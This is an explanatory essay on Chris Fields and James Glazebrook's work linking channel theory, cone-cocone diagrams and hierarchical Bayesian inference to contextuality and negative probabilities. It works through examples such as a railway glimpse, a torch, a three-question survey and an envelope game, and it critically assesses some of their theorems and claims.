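# Chris Fields and James Glazebrook on context-dependent hierarchical Bayesian inference

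## What problem do Fields and Glazebrook address?

Chris Fields, a biophysicist, and James Glazebrook, a mathematician, study how an observer draws conclusions from evidence when the circumstances of observation matter. Their central paper, *Information flow in context-dependent hierarchical Bayesian inference*, appeared online in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in October 2020 and in print in 2022. It combines Bayesian inference, which uses probability to revise beliefs in light of evidence, with channel theory, an account by the logicians Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman of how one part of a system carries information about another. Fields and Glazebrook want a description general enough to cover both a person recognising a friend and a physicist measuring a particle.

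### Inference when the context is uncertain

A passenger looks out of a train window and sees a figure who resembles a friend, Anna. At the village station where Anna catches the morning train about ten people wait, so before looking closely the passenger gives any one of them a 10% chance of being Anna. This starting belief is the prior. The passenger also has to judge how well each possibility predicts the evidence, which statisticians call the likelihood. Suppose Anna would look like this 90% of the time and a stranger 5% of the time. Bayes' rule turns prior and likelihood into a posterior, the belief that the evidence justifies:

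P(Anna | glimpse) = P(glimpse | Anna) × P(Anna) / P(glimpse)

The denominator is the total chance of such a glimpse, whether of Anna or of a stranger: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.135. The posterior is therefore 0.09 / 0.135, or about 67%. Anna almost never waits at the next station, so a sensible prior there is 1 in 1,000. With the same likelihoods, the same glimpse there gives a posterior of less than 2%.

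The denominator is easy to calculate with two possibilities, but the number of terms grows quickly as possibilities are added. Slides from the Gershman Lab illustrate this with someone looking for a light switch in the dark. The brain has to infer the orientation of an edge at every point of the image, and the denominator sums over every possible combination of orientations. With eight orientations at each of a hundred points, the sum has about 10^90 terms, so brains and computers have to approximate it.

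Now suppose the passenger has dozed off and wakes at a platform that is equally likely to belong to either station, so the passenger must infer the context too. The platform has a green roof. From hazy memory, the passenger would expect a green roof 80% of the time at the village station and 20% at the other. Bayes' rule then gives an 80% chance that this is the village. The prior probability for Anna is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about 8%. After the glimpse, the chance that the figure is Anna rises to 61%. The glimpse also raises the chance of the village from 80% to 91%, because a figure who looks like Anna is more likely to appear where Anna usually waits.

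This is a small hierarchical Bayesian model. A belief about the context shapes the expectations below it, and evidence from below revises that belief. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022) illustrates the same structure with a viewer sitting close to a cinema screen. Visual signals update an intermediate-level belief, and the resulting posterior becomes the input to a second inference, which updates a higher-level belief. Predictions run the opposite way, from inside the viewer towards the world.

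Two other ideas from this literature matter for the 2020 paper, active inference and Markov blankets. In active inference, a framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent reduces the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses either by revising the prediction or by acting to change the input, as the passenger does by leaning out to read the station sign. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates a system from everything else, so that if you know the state of the blanket, knowing the outside as well tells you nothing more about the inside.

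### Context dependence and contextuality

The railway example shows context dependence, in which an outcome or its probability changes with the circumstances. Ordinary probability can describe this once the calculation includes the station. In *Contextuality with Disturbance and without*, Dzhafarov and Kujala (2023) mention another everyday case, an experiment in which two questions are asked in both possible orders. If a question gets more yes answers when it comes second, the order has directly affected the answers, an effect researchers call disturbance.

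Contextuality is a stronger condition. Some sets of questions can be asked only a few at a time, and each group that can be asked together forms a context. An investigator can collect the answers in every context and try to fit them into one joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of answers to all the questions. The system is contextual if no joint distribution fits, even after the investigator has allowed for every direct effect of context on the individual answers.

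The idea of contextuality comes from quantum physics, where the outcome of one measurement can depend on which other measurements accompany it. Physicists originally defined contextuality only for systems without disturbance. Dzhafarov and Kujala defend a wider definition that includes systems with disturbance, and they acknowledge that some of their colleagues remain sceptical.

In a footnote to *Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem*, Fields and Glazebrook (2023) distinguish "quantum" or "intrinsic" contextuality from classical, causal context dependence. Readers of the 2020 paper need this distinction because its title refers to context-dependent inference, which is commonplace, but its boldest claims concern the rarer contextuality. Someone who confused the two might conclude that every probability that changes with the setting violates classical probability theory,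 though the passenger's 67% and 2% plainly do not.

### How a person keeps track of an object

Fields and Glazebrook came to study context through a different problem, how anyone knows that a thing they see now is the same thing they saw before. The Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University, where Fields has worked with the biologist Michael Levin since 2014, says this research aims to model how living systems recognise objects, locate them and interact with them as persistent individuals. Fields trained in physics and then took a doctorate in philosophy. Glazebrook works in the department of mathematics and computer science at Eastern Illinois University.

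In their March preprint, *A mosaic of Chu spaces and Channel Theory*, Fields and Glazebrook (2018) brought the two interests together. The preprint begins with a long survey of mathematical tools. A Chu space, in its simplest form, is a table with objects as rows, attributes as columns and a mark wherever an object has an attribute. Barwise and Seligman's classifier has the same form, with particular things (tokens) as the objects and properties (types) as the attributes. The second half of the preprint applies these tools to perception.

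Recognition starts with a short-lived record of one bounded thing, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs named an object file in 1992. One pathway in the visual system extracts location and motion, and another extracts static features such as colour and shape. The brain binds the results into an object file within 50 to 100 milliseconds. Fields and Glazebrook write the object file as an array [F, X, V], whose ones and zeros mark the object's features, position and velocity.

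The visual system then links the object files that it treats as one thing during a single view, which lasts from half a second to a few seconds. It relies more on motion than on appearance, so people see a fast-moving object as one thing even if its colour or shape changes considerably. In the formal description, each object file is a token, and each acceptable string of files is a type that groups such tokens. Grouping the files involves a guess that they represent the same thing, which can be wrong because two different things may appear to follow a single path.

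Each string of files then serves as an object token, a representation of an individual that memory can store and compare with later sightings. A type at one level has thus become a token at the next. People usually recognize an object's kind before its identity, so the passenger sees a person before recognizing Anna.

Matching looks will not be enough to recognize Anna if she has a new coat and a new haircut. Fields and Glazebrook describe two further aids, singular categories and fictive causal histories. A singular category has one member and holds the core properties that identify that individual and change only slowly. A fictive causal history fills the gap between sightings with events the observer never saw, such as Anna going home on Friday, spending the weekend there and walking to the station this morning. The observer builds this history backwards, from the new sighting to the old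 one. Children begin to use such histories at about the age of four. The gap may be a few seconds or the fifty years between a school graduation and a reunion. Core properties can drift over that time, but they cannot all change together, so nobody takes a child with an adult friend's personality to be that friend.

Mathematically, the sets of object tokens available at different moments belong to different classifiers, and the fictive histories supply the maps between them. These maps join end to end to form a channel that represents one object's persistence from the first sighting to the last. Reversing the direction of the maps gives a description of learning. Someone who sees a pangolin for the first time can classify it by its familiar features, notice which properties stay constant over time, form a category for that one animal, and then loosen the criteria to include other pangolins.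 Fields and Glazebrook combine both directions in a cone-cocone diagram, a network of classifiers in which constraints flow up from perception and down from memory.

The account also includes context, since people never meet objects in isolation. The psychologist Bernhard Hommel introduced the term "event file" for a snapshot of several objects interacting in a setting. The information in an event file helps an observer construct the histories that identify each object. Fields and Glazebrook add that if the strict logical links in their diagrams are weakened to conditional probabilities, a sequence of them can work as a chain of Bayesian inferences through a series of memories.

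The half of the preprint on perception redescribes existing findings from psychology and neuroscience and reports no new experiment. It leaves experimenters to determine the rule that decides which strings of sightings count as one object. The formalism therefore cannot predict whether the passenger will accept a particular figure as Anna, but it shows how the steps fit together if the passenger does. Fields and Glazebrook also ask whether the relation between tokens and types, on which their model rests, is well defined, given that it might vary with context or time.

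### From object identity to the 2020 paper

The *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published the work in two parts in 2019, the first on the mathematical tools and the second on the applications. Context became the main subject in the 2020 paper, published in the same journal.

In the paper's abstract, Fields and Glazebrook announce a new general approach to contextuality. They add events, conditions and measurement systems to the earlier framework. They then construct cone-cocone diagrams that must commute, which means that every path of arrows between the same two points must give the same result. This requirement, they say, enforces coherence among the inferences. From these diagrams they build an architecture with a "Bayesian-like hierarchical structure", within which they interpret active inference and Markov blankets. The term "Bayesian-like" allows for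 a structure that resembles the passenger's calculation without obeying all its rules. They also call the architecture scale-free, and explain in a note that they mean levels of organisation as well as physical lengths and times.

The rest of the abstract concerns contextuality in the strong sense. Fields and Glazebrook compare their architecture with rival theories, allow for negative probabilities and discuss how to interpret quantum contextuality. They finish with the frame problem, which is how to specify efficiently what does not change when an agent acts.

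The publisher's open page has only the abstract and notes of the 2020 paper, so this account of its theorems relies on what Fields and Glazebrook later wrote about them. In an appendix to *Sequential measurements, TQFTs, and TQNNs* (2022), they and the physicist Antonino Marcianò outline the Bayesian hierarchy and refer readers to the earlier work for details. Fields and Glazebrook's 2023 paper cites two results without repeating the proofs. Theorem 7.1 links contextuality to measurements that do not commute, and Corollary 8.1 links the absence of intrinsic contextuality to one kind of solution to the frame problem.

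These restatements use the vocabulary of a later project. From 2022 onwards, Fields and Glazebrook's joint papers centre on the quantum reference frame, a physical standard of measurement, such as a clock or a metre stick, that they treat as a quantum system. In *Neurons as hierarchies of quantum reference frames*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2022) explain that the physical standard matters because Alice cannot tell Bob what "1 metre" means unless Bob already has something that works as a metre stick. They then use cone-cocone diagrams to model nerve cells as layered measuring devices of this kind.

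Fields and Glazebrook have continued to collaborate since. Eastern Illinois University lists four joint articles from 2024, including one on the limits of self-representation in physical systems and another on undecidability in physical interactions. Their book-length *Distributed Information and Computation in Generic Quantum Systems* (2025) returns to Chu spaces, active inference, contextuality and the frame problem.

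In 2023 Fields and Glazebrook present Theorem 7.1 as a result about quantum reference frames. The 2020 abstract does not use that term and refers instead to measurement systems. The original theorem may therefore rest on different definitions, or cover a narrower class of cases, than the later restatements suggest.

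## How do cone-cocone diagrams represent Bayesian inference?

Fields and Glazebrook build their diagrams from parts that describe which things have which properties, and how facts about one thing determine facts about another. These parts involve no probability until Fields and Glazebrook loosen a strict logical rule. A torch with a switch and a bulb can illustrate each step.

### A torch in channel theory

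For example, at nine in the evening a kitchen torch is on and shining, and a car torch is off and dark. One classifier has the two switches as its tokens and ON as its only type. Its relation records that the kitchen switch is ON and the car switch is not. A second classifier describes the bulbs in the same way, with the type LIT. A third has the two whole torches as its tokens, and its types are "switch on" and "bulb lit".

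An infomorphism links the switch classifier to the torch classifier. It maps types forward, from ON to "switch on", and tokens backward, from each torch to its own switch. The two maps have to fit together. For any token b of the second classifier and any type a of the first,

f(b) has type a exactly when b has type f(a).

So the kitchen torch's switch is ON exactly when the kitchen torch has the type "switch on". This would fail if the map sent the kitchen torch to the car's switch. The map on tokens runs backward, from torches to switches, because every torch has a switch but a spare switch belongs to no torch. *Theoretical Foundation of Colored Petri Net through an Analysis of their Markings* (2022) describes an infomorphism as a part-to-whole relationship, which fits the torch example. The definition also covers looser links, such as decoding a message.

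A second infomorphism links the bulbs to the torches. Two arrows now meet at the torch classifier, which makes it the core of a channel. Barwise and Seligman call the tokens of a core "connections" because each one connects particular things, as the kitchen torch connects its switch with its bulb. In both torches the bulb is lit exactly when the switch is on, so someone who knows this and sees only that the kitchen switch is on can conclude that the kitchen bulb is lit. Fields and Glazebrook compare the core to a blackboard on which several classifiers exchange information.

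Channels can also join end to end. Fields and Glazebrook retell an example from Barwise and Seligman about a person reading a map that shows a mountain. One core contains events in which people look at maps, and another contains events in which people make maps of places. The combined core keeps only pairs of events that involve the same map. It also merges types that translate the same feature of that map. The diagram then commutes, and the reader's perception carries information about the mountain.

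These arrows all run into a core and form a cocone. A cone has arrows running from a core to the parts, and a cone-cocone diagram combines the two. *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems* (Fields, Friston and colleagues, 2022) describes the core as both an "answer" computed from the inputs and an "instruction" that drives the outputs. For the torch, the answer might be that the bulb is lit, and the instruction might be to turn the switch on.

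The outgoing arrow has to meet the same condition as the incoming one. It must translate "bulb lit" into ON, so every torch must be lit exactly when its switch is on. If one torch has a flat battery, the translation fails, because its switch is ON while its bulb is dark, and the switch classifier has no type that matches. With only yes-or-no facts, this diagram can describe a perfect torch but not one with an ageing battery.

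### From strict laws to probabilities

The rule "every torch with its switch on has its bulb lit" is a sequent. A sequent relates two sets of types, M and N, and holds when every token with all the types in M has at least one of the types in N. With one type on each side, it means "every M is N". A local logic consists of a classifier, a set of sequents, and the normal tokens, which obey all the sequents.

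Fields and Glazebrook illustrate this with birdwatching. If every bird seen so far could fly, the local logic of those sightings may include the sequent "every bird flies". A penguin seen later is not a normal token of that logic, and a new logic that admits it has to drop the sequent. Similarly, a logic that admits a torch with a flat battery has to drop the sequent "every torch with its switch on has its bulb lit".

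An infomorphism always preserves valid sequents in one direction, but not always in the other. A classifier is a two-valued Chu space, and an infomorphism is the standard map between such spaces with its direction reversed. *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces*, a note whose main result Fields and Glazebrook credit to the logician van Benthem, identifies exactly which statements the map preserves. A law that holds for every switch also holds, in translation, for every torch, but a law that holds for every torch can fail for a switch that isn't in one. For example, every torch may have a clean switch while the spare switch in the drawer is corroded.

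To bring in probability, Fields and Glazebrook weaken "every M is N" to "a token that is M has some probability of being N", which is written P(N|M). In the neuron paper, Fields and colleagues describe this probability correctly in words but write P(M|N) in the equation that follows, and the same reversal appears in the free energy paper. The two probabilities can differ. If current flows in 90% of torches with the switch on, and never with the switch off, then P(current | on) is 0.9 but P(on | current) is 1. Getting from the first to the second by Bayes' rule requires a prior.

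The neuron paper also summarises how the 2020 paper handles context, using a set X of events, a set Y of conditions, and a set Z of contexts, such as detectors or methods of measurement. The events are the tokens of a new classifier, and each type is a condition paired with a context. Under one interpretation, the table entry for an event is its conditional probability given that pair, rather than yes or no. Some conditions in Y are visible to the observer and others are hidden.

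Suppose a neighbour looks across the garden and reports whether a torch is shining. The report is the event. The switch, which is on, is a visible condition, and the age of the battery is a hidden one. The context is daylight, in which the neighbour notices a shining torch 80% of the time and mistakes a glint on the glass of an unlit one for light 30% of the time. A fresh battery always drives a current, and an old one only half the time.

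With a fresh battery, the chance that the neighbour reports a light is 80%. With an old one it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 55%. If 80% of batteries are fresh, the overall chance is 75%. Suppose the neighbour reports no light. This happens 45% of the time with an old battery and 20% of the time with a fresh one, so Bayes' rule raises the chance that the battery is old from 20% to 36%. If only the context changes, to a dark shed where there is no glint, a neighbour who makes no mistakes there could conclude from the same observation that the battery is certainly old.

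Larger diagrams represent several dependencies at once. Both 2022 papers give an example with five events and the joint probability

P(a, b, c, d, e) = P(a) × P(b) × P(c | a) × P(d | a and b) × P(e | d).

For the torch, a could be a switch in the on position, b a fresh battery, c an audible click, d a current and e a report of light. The click depends only on the switch, the current depends on the switch and the battery, and the report depends only on the current. If the switch is on half the time and the owner hears 90% of clicks, the chance that all five events occur is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.8, or about 29%. A full table for five yes-or-no events needs 31 independent numbers, while this factorisation needs only ten. The diagram shares this advantage with Bayesian networks.

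### The probability of a shortcut

Fields and colleagues call an arrow that runs straight to the core, bypassing the rest of a chain of inferences, an "insight". They say that for the diagram to commute, the probability of each insight must equal the combined probability of the steps it replaces. The free energy paper states explicitly that the probability on any arrow must equal the product of the probabilities along any other directed path between the same two points.

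The torch example shows a problem with this rule. When the switch is on, the chance of a current is 0.9, and when there is a current, the chance that the neighbour reports a light is 0.8. The product is 0.72, but the actual chance that the neighbour reports a light when the switch is on is 0.75. The remaining 0.03 comes from cases in which no current flows and the neighbour reports a light anyway (0.1 × 0.3).

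The rule holds if we take the product as the probability that every step in the chain occurs. The chance that a current flows and the neighbour then reports a light is 0.72. This reading fits the neuron paper's remark that the product is the probability that the answer is "right". But 0.72 is then not the probability of a report given the switch, so it cannot be the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

The rule works better if each arrow carries a table of conditional probabilities, called a Markov kernel. The first table gives the chances of current and no current for each position of the switch. The second gives the chances of a report and no report with and without a current. Multiplying the tables as matrices adds up the probabilities of the routes through every intermediate state. With the switch on, this gives the correct probability of a report, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Fields and colleagues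 already use Markov kernels in both papers to describe how an observer's records change over time, so this reading requires no new mathematics. It also allows for P(d | a and b), which depends on the switch and the battery together and can't be expressed by a single number on either arrow.

Even this version assumes that the switch affects the report only through the current. A neighbour who can see the switch might expect a light and be more likely to report one. Multiplying the tables would then give the wrong figure, although an ordinary joint distribution would still describe the situation.

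Other researchers who apply category theory to Bayesian inference make Markov kernels the arrows from the start. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, the source of the cinema-screen example, pairs each forward prediction with a backward update in a structure called a Bayesian lens. Suppose the switch is on half the time and the neighbour reports a light. The first backward update gives a 69% chance that a current is flowing. The second allows for the switch being on without a current and gives a 71% chance that the switch is on. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole chain at once gives the same result.

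Each backward step in this calculation uses a prior, so reversing the arrows of a cocone, as Fields and Glazebrook do to obtain a cone, is not enough to turn a prediction into an inference. Fields and colleagues point readers to an alternative treatment that uses monoidal categories, in which processes can run in parallel as well as in sequence. Channel theory's advantage is that its tokens identify which switch belongs to which torch, whereas a Markov kernel by itself records only how often one kind of state follows another. This matters for the problem of object identity, from which Fields and Glazebrook began.

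### Neural networks, workspaces and Turing machines

The two halves of a cone-cocone diagram correspond to perception and action in active inference. In the free energy paper, an agent learns a Markov kernel that predicts its next observation, and the agent's prediction error is the distance between that kernel and the true one. For example, someone with an unreliable torch can reduce this error by expecting it to light less often (perception) or by replacing the battery (action).

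Fields and Glazebrook connect channels with neural networks using 2003 work by Kikuchi and colleagues on a three-layer perceptron, an early kind of network. Here a token of the core is one complete setting of the network's weights, the numbers that fix the strength of its connections. Each setting has two parts, the weights into the middle layer and the weights out of it. A procedure for adjusting the weights corresponds to a local logic on the core.

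In the 2022 papers, classifiers are instead the nodes of the network, infomorphisms are its connections, and probabilities on the infomorphisms are its weights. Fields and colleagues say this is enough to map a diagram to an arbitrary network, as long as the probabilities obey the usual axioms. But the weights in an ordinary neural network can be negative or greater than one, so the mapping also needs a rule for converting between weights and probabilities.

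Fields and colleagues also compare their diagrams with variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a probability distribution over a few hidden variables and then approximately reconstruct the input from it. A cone-cocone diagram has a similar bow-tie shape when many classifiers feed a core that sends its output to a smaller set. However, this shape does not supply an autoencoder's training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises hidden distributions that stray far from a prior.

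The comparison with the global neuronal workspace is based on the same shape. According to this theory of consciousness, information becomes conscious when a central system broadcasts it to many specialised parts of the brain. In the neuron paper, Fields and colleagues say that a bow-tie diagram describes this kind of broadcast. A central question for the theory is which of several competing signals enters the workspace. In their 2018 preprint, Fields and Glazebrook cite work that uses feedback between networks to predict the winner, but that prediction depends on the strengths of the connections as well as their layout.

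Fields, Glazebrook and colleagues make their broadest claim in *Amplituhedra for generic quantum processes via the TQNN representation of UQC* (2026, first posted in 2025 and since revised). They say that quantum reference frames built as cone-cocone diagrams are Turing-complete "up to memory resources". A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer can, given enough time and memory. They support this with an earlier theorem, apparently the one in *Sequential measurements, TQFTs, and TQNNs* that every quantum reference frame can take the form of a cone-cocone diagram.

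The proof of that theorem starts with a device that detects a single value. The 10 cm mark on a metre stick, for example, responds only to lengths within a millimetre of 10 cm. In the diagram, each classifier checks one position in a string of bits, and the core responds only if all the checks succeed. Another core combines many such devices and responds if any of them does. Combining AND with OR this way is a standard method of expressing any finite table of yes-or-no answers.

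This construction gives a diagram for inputs of one fixed length. A Turing machine can accept inputs of any length, so a single finite diagram cannot match it. A series of diagrams, one for each length, could do so if a mechanical procedure generated them all. The phrase "up to memory resources" is therefore important. In a footnote, Fields and colleagues offer a different reason, that Chu spaces and the maps between them form a Turing-complete language. That would show that the notation can express any program, as Python can, but not that a brain works by running diagrams.

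The same problem affects the other comparisons. A notation that can express every computation is compatible with every theory of how the mind computes, so successfully translating a theory into it is not evidence for that theory. The notation can still be useful because it lets researchers state one condition, such as commutation, for perception, measurement and machine learning, and ask what follows when the condition fails. Predictions about a particular brain or machine have to come from what researchers add to the notation.

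### Predictions about neurons

A nerve cell receives signals through dendrites, branching fibres covered with small contact points called spines. A single branch can have about 1,000 spines, and a whole dendritic tree up to 30,000. If every spine received signals from a different, independent cell, the branch would pick up only noise. If all the signals came from one cell, the branch would follow that cell's activity almost like a digital receiver. Real branches fall between these extremes, and in the neuron paper Fields and colleagues treat each one as a small observer that has to separate meaningful coincidences from accidental ones.

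Fields and colleagues argue that a branch can do this by rearranging its spines. It should gather related inputs on separate side branches and move random inputs away from the points where branches join. A junction then detects when two distinct sources are active together. Fields and colleagues count this rearrangement as active inference because it changes the signals the branch receives.

Fields and colleagues therefore predict that branches sending more informative signals towards the cell body will receive more of the resources that keep them alive, and that dendritic trees will gradually change shape to carry as much information as possible. They propose to test this by comparing the activity of individual branches with the active transport of material within them.

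They did not carry out such a test. They say that existing research on dendritic remodelling generally supports the prediction, and they cite two reviews from 2020. That is weaker evidence than an experiment designed to prove the prediction wrong. Even a clear positive result would not show whether the diagrams had contributed anything. As they acknowledge in the neuron paper, earlier work, including a 2011 paper by Stefan Kiebel and Karl Friston, had already described dendrites as organising themselves to reduce surprise at their inputs. That idea also implies that branches should favour informative connections. To support the diagrams in particular, an experiment would have to measure something that the two accounts predict differently.

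## When does context rule out a single probability distribution?

Fields and Glazebrook connect contextuality with diagrams that do not commute. A small example, not from their work, shows how a set of answers can be incompatible with any joint probability distribution.

### A survey with no joint distribution

*True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary survey about whether people like chocolate, fear pain and see a dentist regularly. Each person answers only two of the three questions, so there are three contexts, one for each pair. In every context, half the people say yes to each question, but nobody gives the same answer to both.

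A joint distribution would give a probability to each of the eight possible sets of three answers. In each set, either all three answers match and no pair disagrees, or one answer differs from the other two and exactly two pairs disagree. The three probabilities of disagreement therefore add up to at most 2 under any joint distribution. In the survey each of them is 1, so they add up to 3 and no joint distribution fits.

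Each person could produce the survey's results by tossing a coin to answer one question and then giving the opposite answer to the other. The results do rule out that people arrive with fixed answers to all three questions and that the interviewer chooses which two to ask without knowing those answers.

The same limit applies to a machine-learning model trained on the survey. If the model represents the three answers with one joint distribution, its predicted rate of disagreement averages at most two-thirds across the pairs, while the true rate is 100%. A model that also takes the choice of pair as an input can match the data exactly.

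### Negative weights

A joint description does exist if some of the weights can be negative. Give −1/4 to each of the two sets in which all the answers match, and +1/4 to each of the other six. These signed probabilities add up to 1. To find what they predict for chocolate and pain, add the weights for the two possible dentist answers:

| Chocolate | Pain | Dentist: yes | Dentist: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
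| Yes | Yes | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| Yes | No | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1/2 |
| No | Yes | +1/4 | +1/4 | 1/2 |
| No | No | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

The totals match the survey, in which the two answers never agree and each of the opposite combinations occurs half the time. The weights treat all three questions alike, so the totals for the other pairs match too. Nobody can observe a negative probability directly, because that would mean asking one person all three questions.

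Some weights here must be negative. The probabilities of disagreement must add up to 3, and each mixed set of answers contributes twice its weight to that sum. The six mixed sets therefore need a total weight of 3/2, which leaves −1/2 for the two sets in which all the answers match.

Abramsky and Brandenburger (2014), in *An Operational Interpretation of Negative Probabilities and No-Signalling Models*, give such weights a practical meaning. They attach a plus or minus sign to each event and let opposite signs cancel. For the survey, a computer could draw 800 sets of answers, 100 of each kind, and mark the 200 sets whose answers all match with a minus and the other 600 with a plus. The net count is 600 − 200 = 400. Among sets with yes to both chocolate and pain, 100 minuses cancel 100 pluses. Among sets with yes to chocolate and no to pain, there are 200 pluses, half the net count.

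Abramsky and Brandenburger showed in earlier work that a signed joint distribution exists exactly when the contexts agree wherever they overlap. In the survey, for example, chocolate gets 50% yes in both of its pairs. Physicists call this agreement no-signalling. *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (2011) proves that quantum measurements satisfy it. Some hypothetical systems with stronger correlations than quantum theory allows also satisfy it, so needing negative weights does not show that a system is quantum.

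Fields and Glazebrook say in the abstract of their 2020 paper that their framework accommodates negative probabilities, which leads to "signed information flow". The phrase suggests a diagram whose arrows can carry negative conditional probabilities. Such a diagram would need a new rule for combining them. Ordinarily, the probability of three yeses is the chance of yes to chocolate, times the chance of yes to pain given that answer, times the chance of yes to the dentist given both. In the survey, the second factor is zero, so the product cannot equal the required −1/4, and the third factor is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero.

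### What Theorem 7.1 claims

In the neuron paper, Fields and colleagues summarise Theorem 7.1 and Corollary 7.1 of the 2020 paper as follows: if a diagram does not commute, no consistent conditional distribution covers the whole system, and this characterises intrinsic contextuality. In *The physical meaning of the holographic principle* (2022), Fields, Glazebrook and Marcianò add that the core is typically the part that cannot be defined. In the 2023 version, Fields and Glazebrook say that two reference frames that do not commute have no joint distribution.

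This argument links three conditions: a diagram commutes (path-independence), the order of measurements makes no difference (order-independence), and a joint distribution exists.

In quantum theory, order-independence provably implies a joint distribution. Ellingsen (2026), in *On Contextuality as a Feature of Logic and Probability Theory*, reviews the standard rule, which gives a joint probability for any set of events whose operators commute. The rule gives none for events whose operators do not commute, but some other distribution may still fit the data. For example, a physicist might measure a particle's spin along either of two axes, but never both. These measurements do not commute, but each context contains only one of them, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives a joint distribution that fits everything the physicist sees.

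Contextuality therefore requires overlapping contexts, but overlap does not guarantee it. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, point out that measurements on the same pair of entangled particles can be contextual for one choice of axes and not for another.

Outside quantum theory, order-independence does not guarantee a joint distribution. The three-question survey could give the same results whichever question came first in each pair and still have no joint distribution for all three answers. Ideal quantum measurements could not produce these results, because if every pair of measurements commutes, the standard quantum rule gives a joint distribution for all three.

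The link between path-independence and a joint distribution depends on what the diagram contains. A survey diagram can have one classifier for each question and one for each pair of questions, with arrows from each question to the two pairs that include it. The tokens for a pair are the combinations of answers that occur, yes–no and no–yes. No two routes in this diagram join the same points, so it commutes automatically. It also has a core, built as in the map-reading example by keeping only compatible combinations of tokens. No combination is compatible, so the core has no tokens. With yes-or-no classifiers, then, a diagram can commute even though the survey it describes is contextual.

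Requiring the core to have tokens would deal with the survey but would miss subtler cases. Ellingsen describes a game in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two envelopes each, A0 and A1 for Alice, B0 and B1 for Bob. Every envelope contains a 0 or a 1, and each player opens only one. In one version, the results over many rounds are:

| Envelopes opened | Both 0 | Alice 0, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 0 | Both 1 |
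|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 and B0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A0 and B1 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| A1 and B0 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| A1 and B1 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

In *What an Observer Reads off a Holographic Screen*, Oggad, Glazebrook and Fields (2026) use four of these entries to prove that no joint distribution exists. A0 and B0 both contain 0 half the time. Whenever they do, there are three possibilities for the other two envelopes. If B1 contains 1, then A0 and B1 show 0 and 1. If A1 contains 1, then A1 and B0 show 1 and 0. Otherwise, A1 and B1 both contain 0. The table gives each of these results a probability of 1/8, so together they can account for at most 3/8 of the rounds, which is less than the half they need to cover.

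Eight of the sixteen ways to fill the envelopes are still possible, so a core made of possible fillings would have tokens. The contradiction appears only in the probabilities. To capture it, the core has to carry a joint distribution, and the arrows have to extract from it the probabilities for each pair of envelopes. The diagram then commutes exactly when the joint distribution reproduces every row of the table. On this reading, the theorem correctly links commutation to contextuality, but the link follows almost directly from the definitions.

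Theorem 9 in *Sequential measurements, TQFTs, and TQNNs* concludes that a non-commuting diagram has at least one section that cannot be defined. A section is a choice of data at every point of a diagram that agrees along every arrow. The proof relies on a step from the proof of Theorem 7.1, that a non-commuting diagram lacks a core or an arrow, so Theorem 9 does not independently support Theorem 7.1.

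### The sheaf approach

Oggad and colleagues analyse the envelope game with the sheaf approach, which Abramsky and Brandenburger introduced in 2011. A sheaf is a mathematical structure that attaches data to the parts of a whole, so that data which agree wherever the parts overlap can be combined. Lists of definite answers combine this way. If one list covers A0 and B0, another covers B0 and A1, and they agree about B0, they form a single list covering all three. Probability distributions, however, can agree on every overlap and still have no global section, which here means a joint distribution over all the measurements.

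The approach also ranks cases by strength. The envelope game is at the weakest level because some complete fillings are possible, but no assignment of probabilities to them fits the game. The three-question survey is at the strongest level because every complete set of answers includes a pair that never occurs.

Fields, Glazebrook and Marcianò note that their Theorem 9 resembles the sheaf result. They also propose a measure called the contextuality dimension, which is the smallest number of basic classifiers one would have to remove from one reference frame before its diagram could combine with another's. They compare it with the contextual fraction, an existing measure of how much of the data a joint distribution cannot explain. In the envelope game the contextual fraction is 1/4, because envelopes filled in advance could account for at most three-quarters of the statistics. The fraction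 depends only on the data, whereas the contextuality dimension also depends on how many classifiers the researcher uses to describe the device.

The proof by Oggad and colleagues is a short arithmetic calculation that needs no cone-cocone diagram. In this case, at least, Fields and Glazebrook's own recent work establishes contextuality without the 2020 construction.

### Allowing for direct influence

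In everyday settings, a variable shared by two contexts seldom has the same distribution in both. For example, mentioning the dentist may make people less willing to say they like chocolate. Dzhafarov and Kujala's Contextuality-by-Default approach separates such direct influence from contextuality.

It treats the answers to one question in two contexts as two different random variables. An analyst first works out the maximum rate at which they could agree, given their separate frequencies. If 60% of people say yes in one context and 75% in the other, the answers could agree at most 85% of the time. The analyst then looks for a joint distribution that reaches the maximum for every question and reproduces the results within each context. If none exists, the system is contextual.

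For four two-way choices paired like the envelopes, this gives a simple test for contextuality. The two options of each choice are scored +1 and −1, and the two scores in each context are multiplied and averaged. S is the largest absolute value we can get by adding three of these four averages and subtracting the other. D is the sum of the absolute changes in each choice's average score between its two contexts. The system is contextual exactly when S − D is greater than 2. In the envelope game, S is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.5 and D is 0, so the game is contextual.

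Ellingsen uses a broader definition, under which any system without a joint distribution is contextual. Suppose the referee in the envelope game cheats by changing the numbers after the players choose, so that both players find 1 when they open A0 and B0 or A1 and B1, and both find 0 otherwise. No way of filling the envelopes beforehand could produce these results, so Ellingsen counts the system as contextual. It is not contextual under Contextuality-by-Default, where S is 2 and D is 8, because direct influence explains all of the results.

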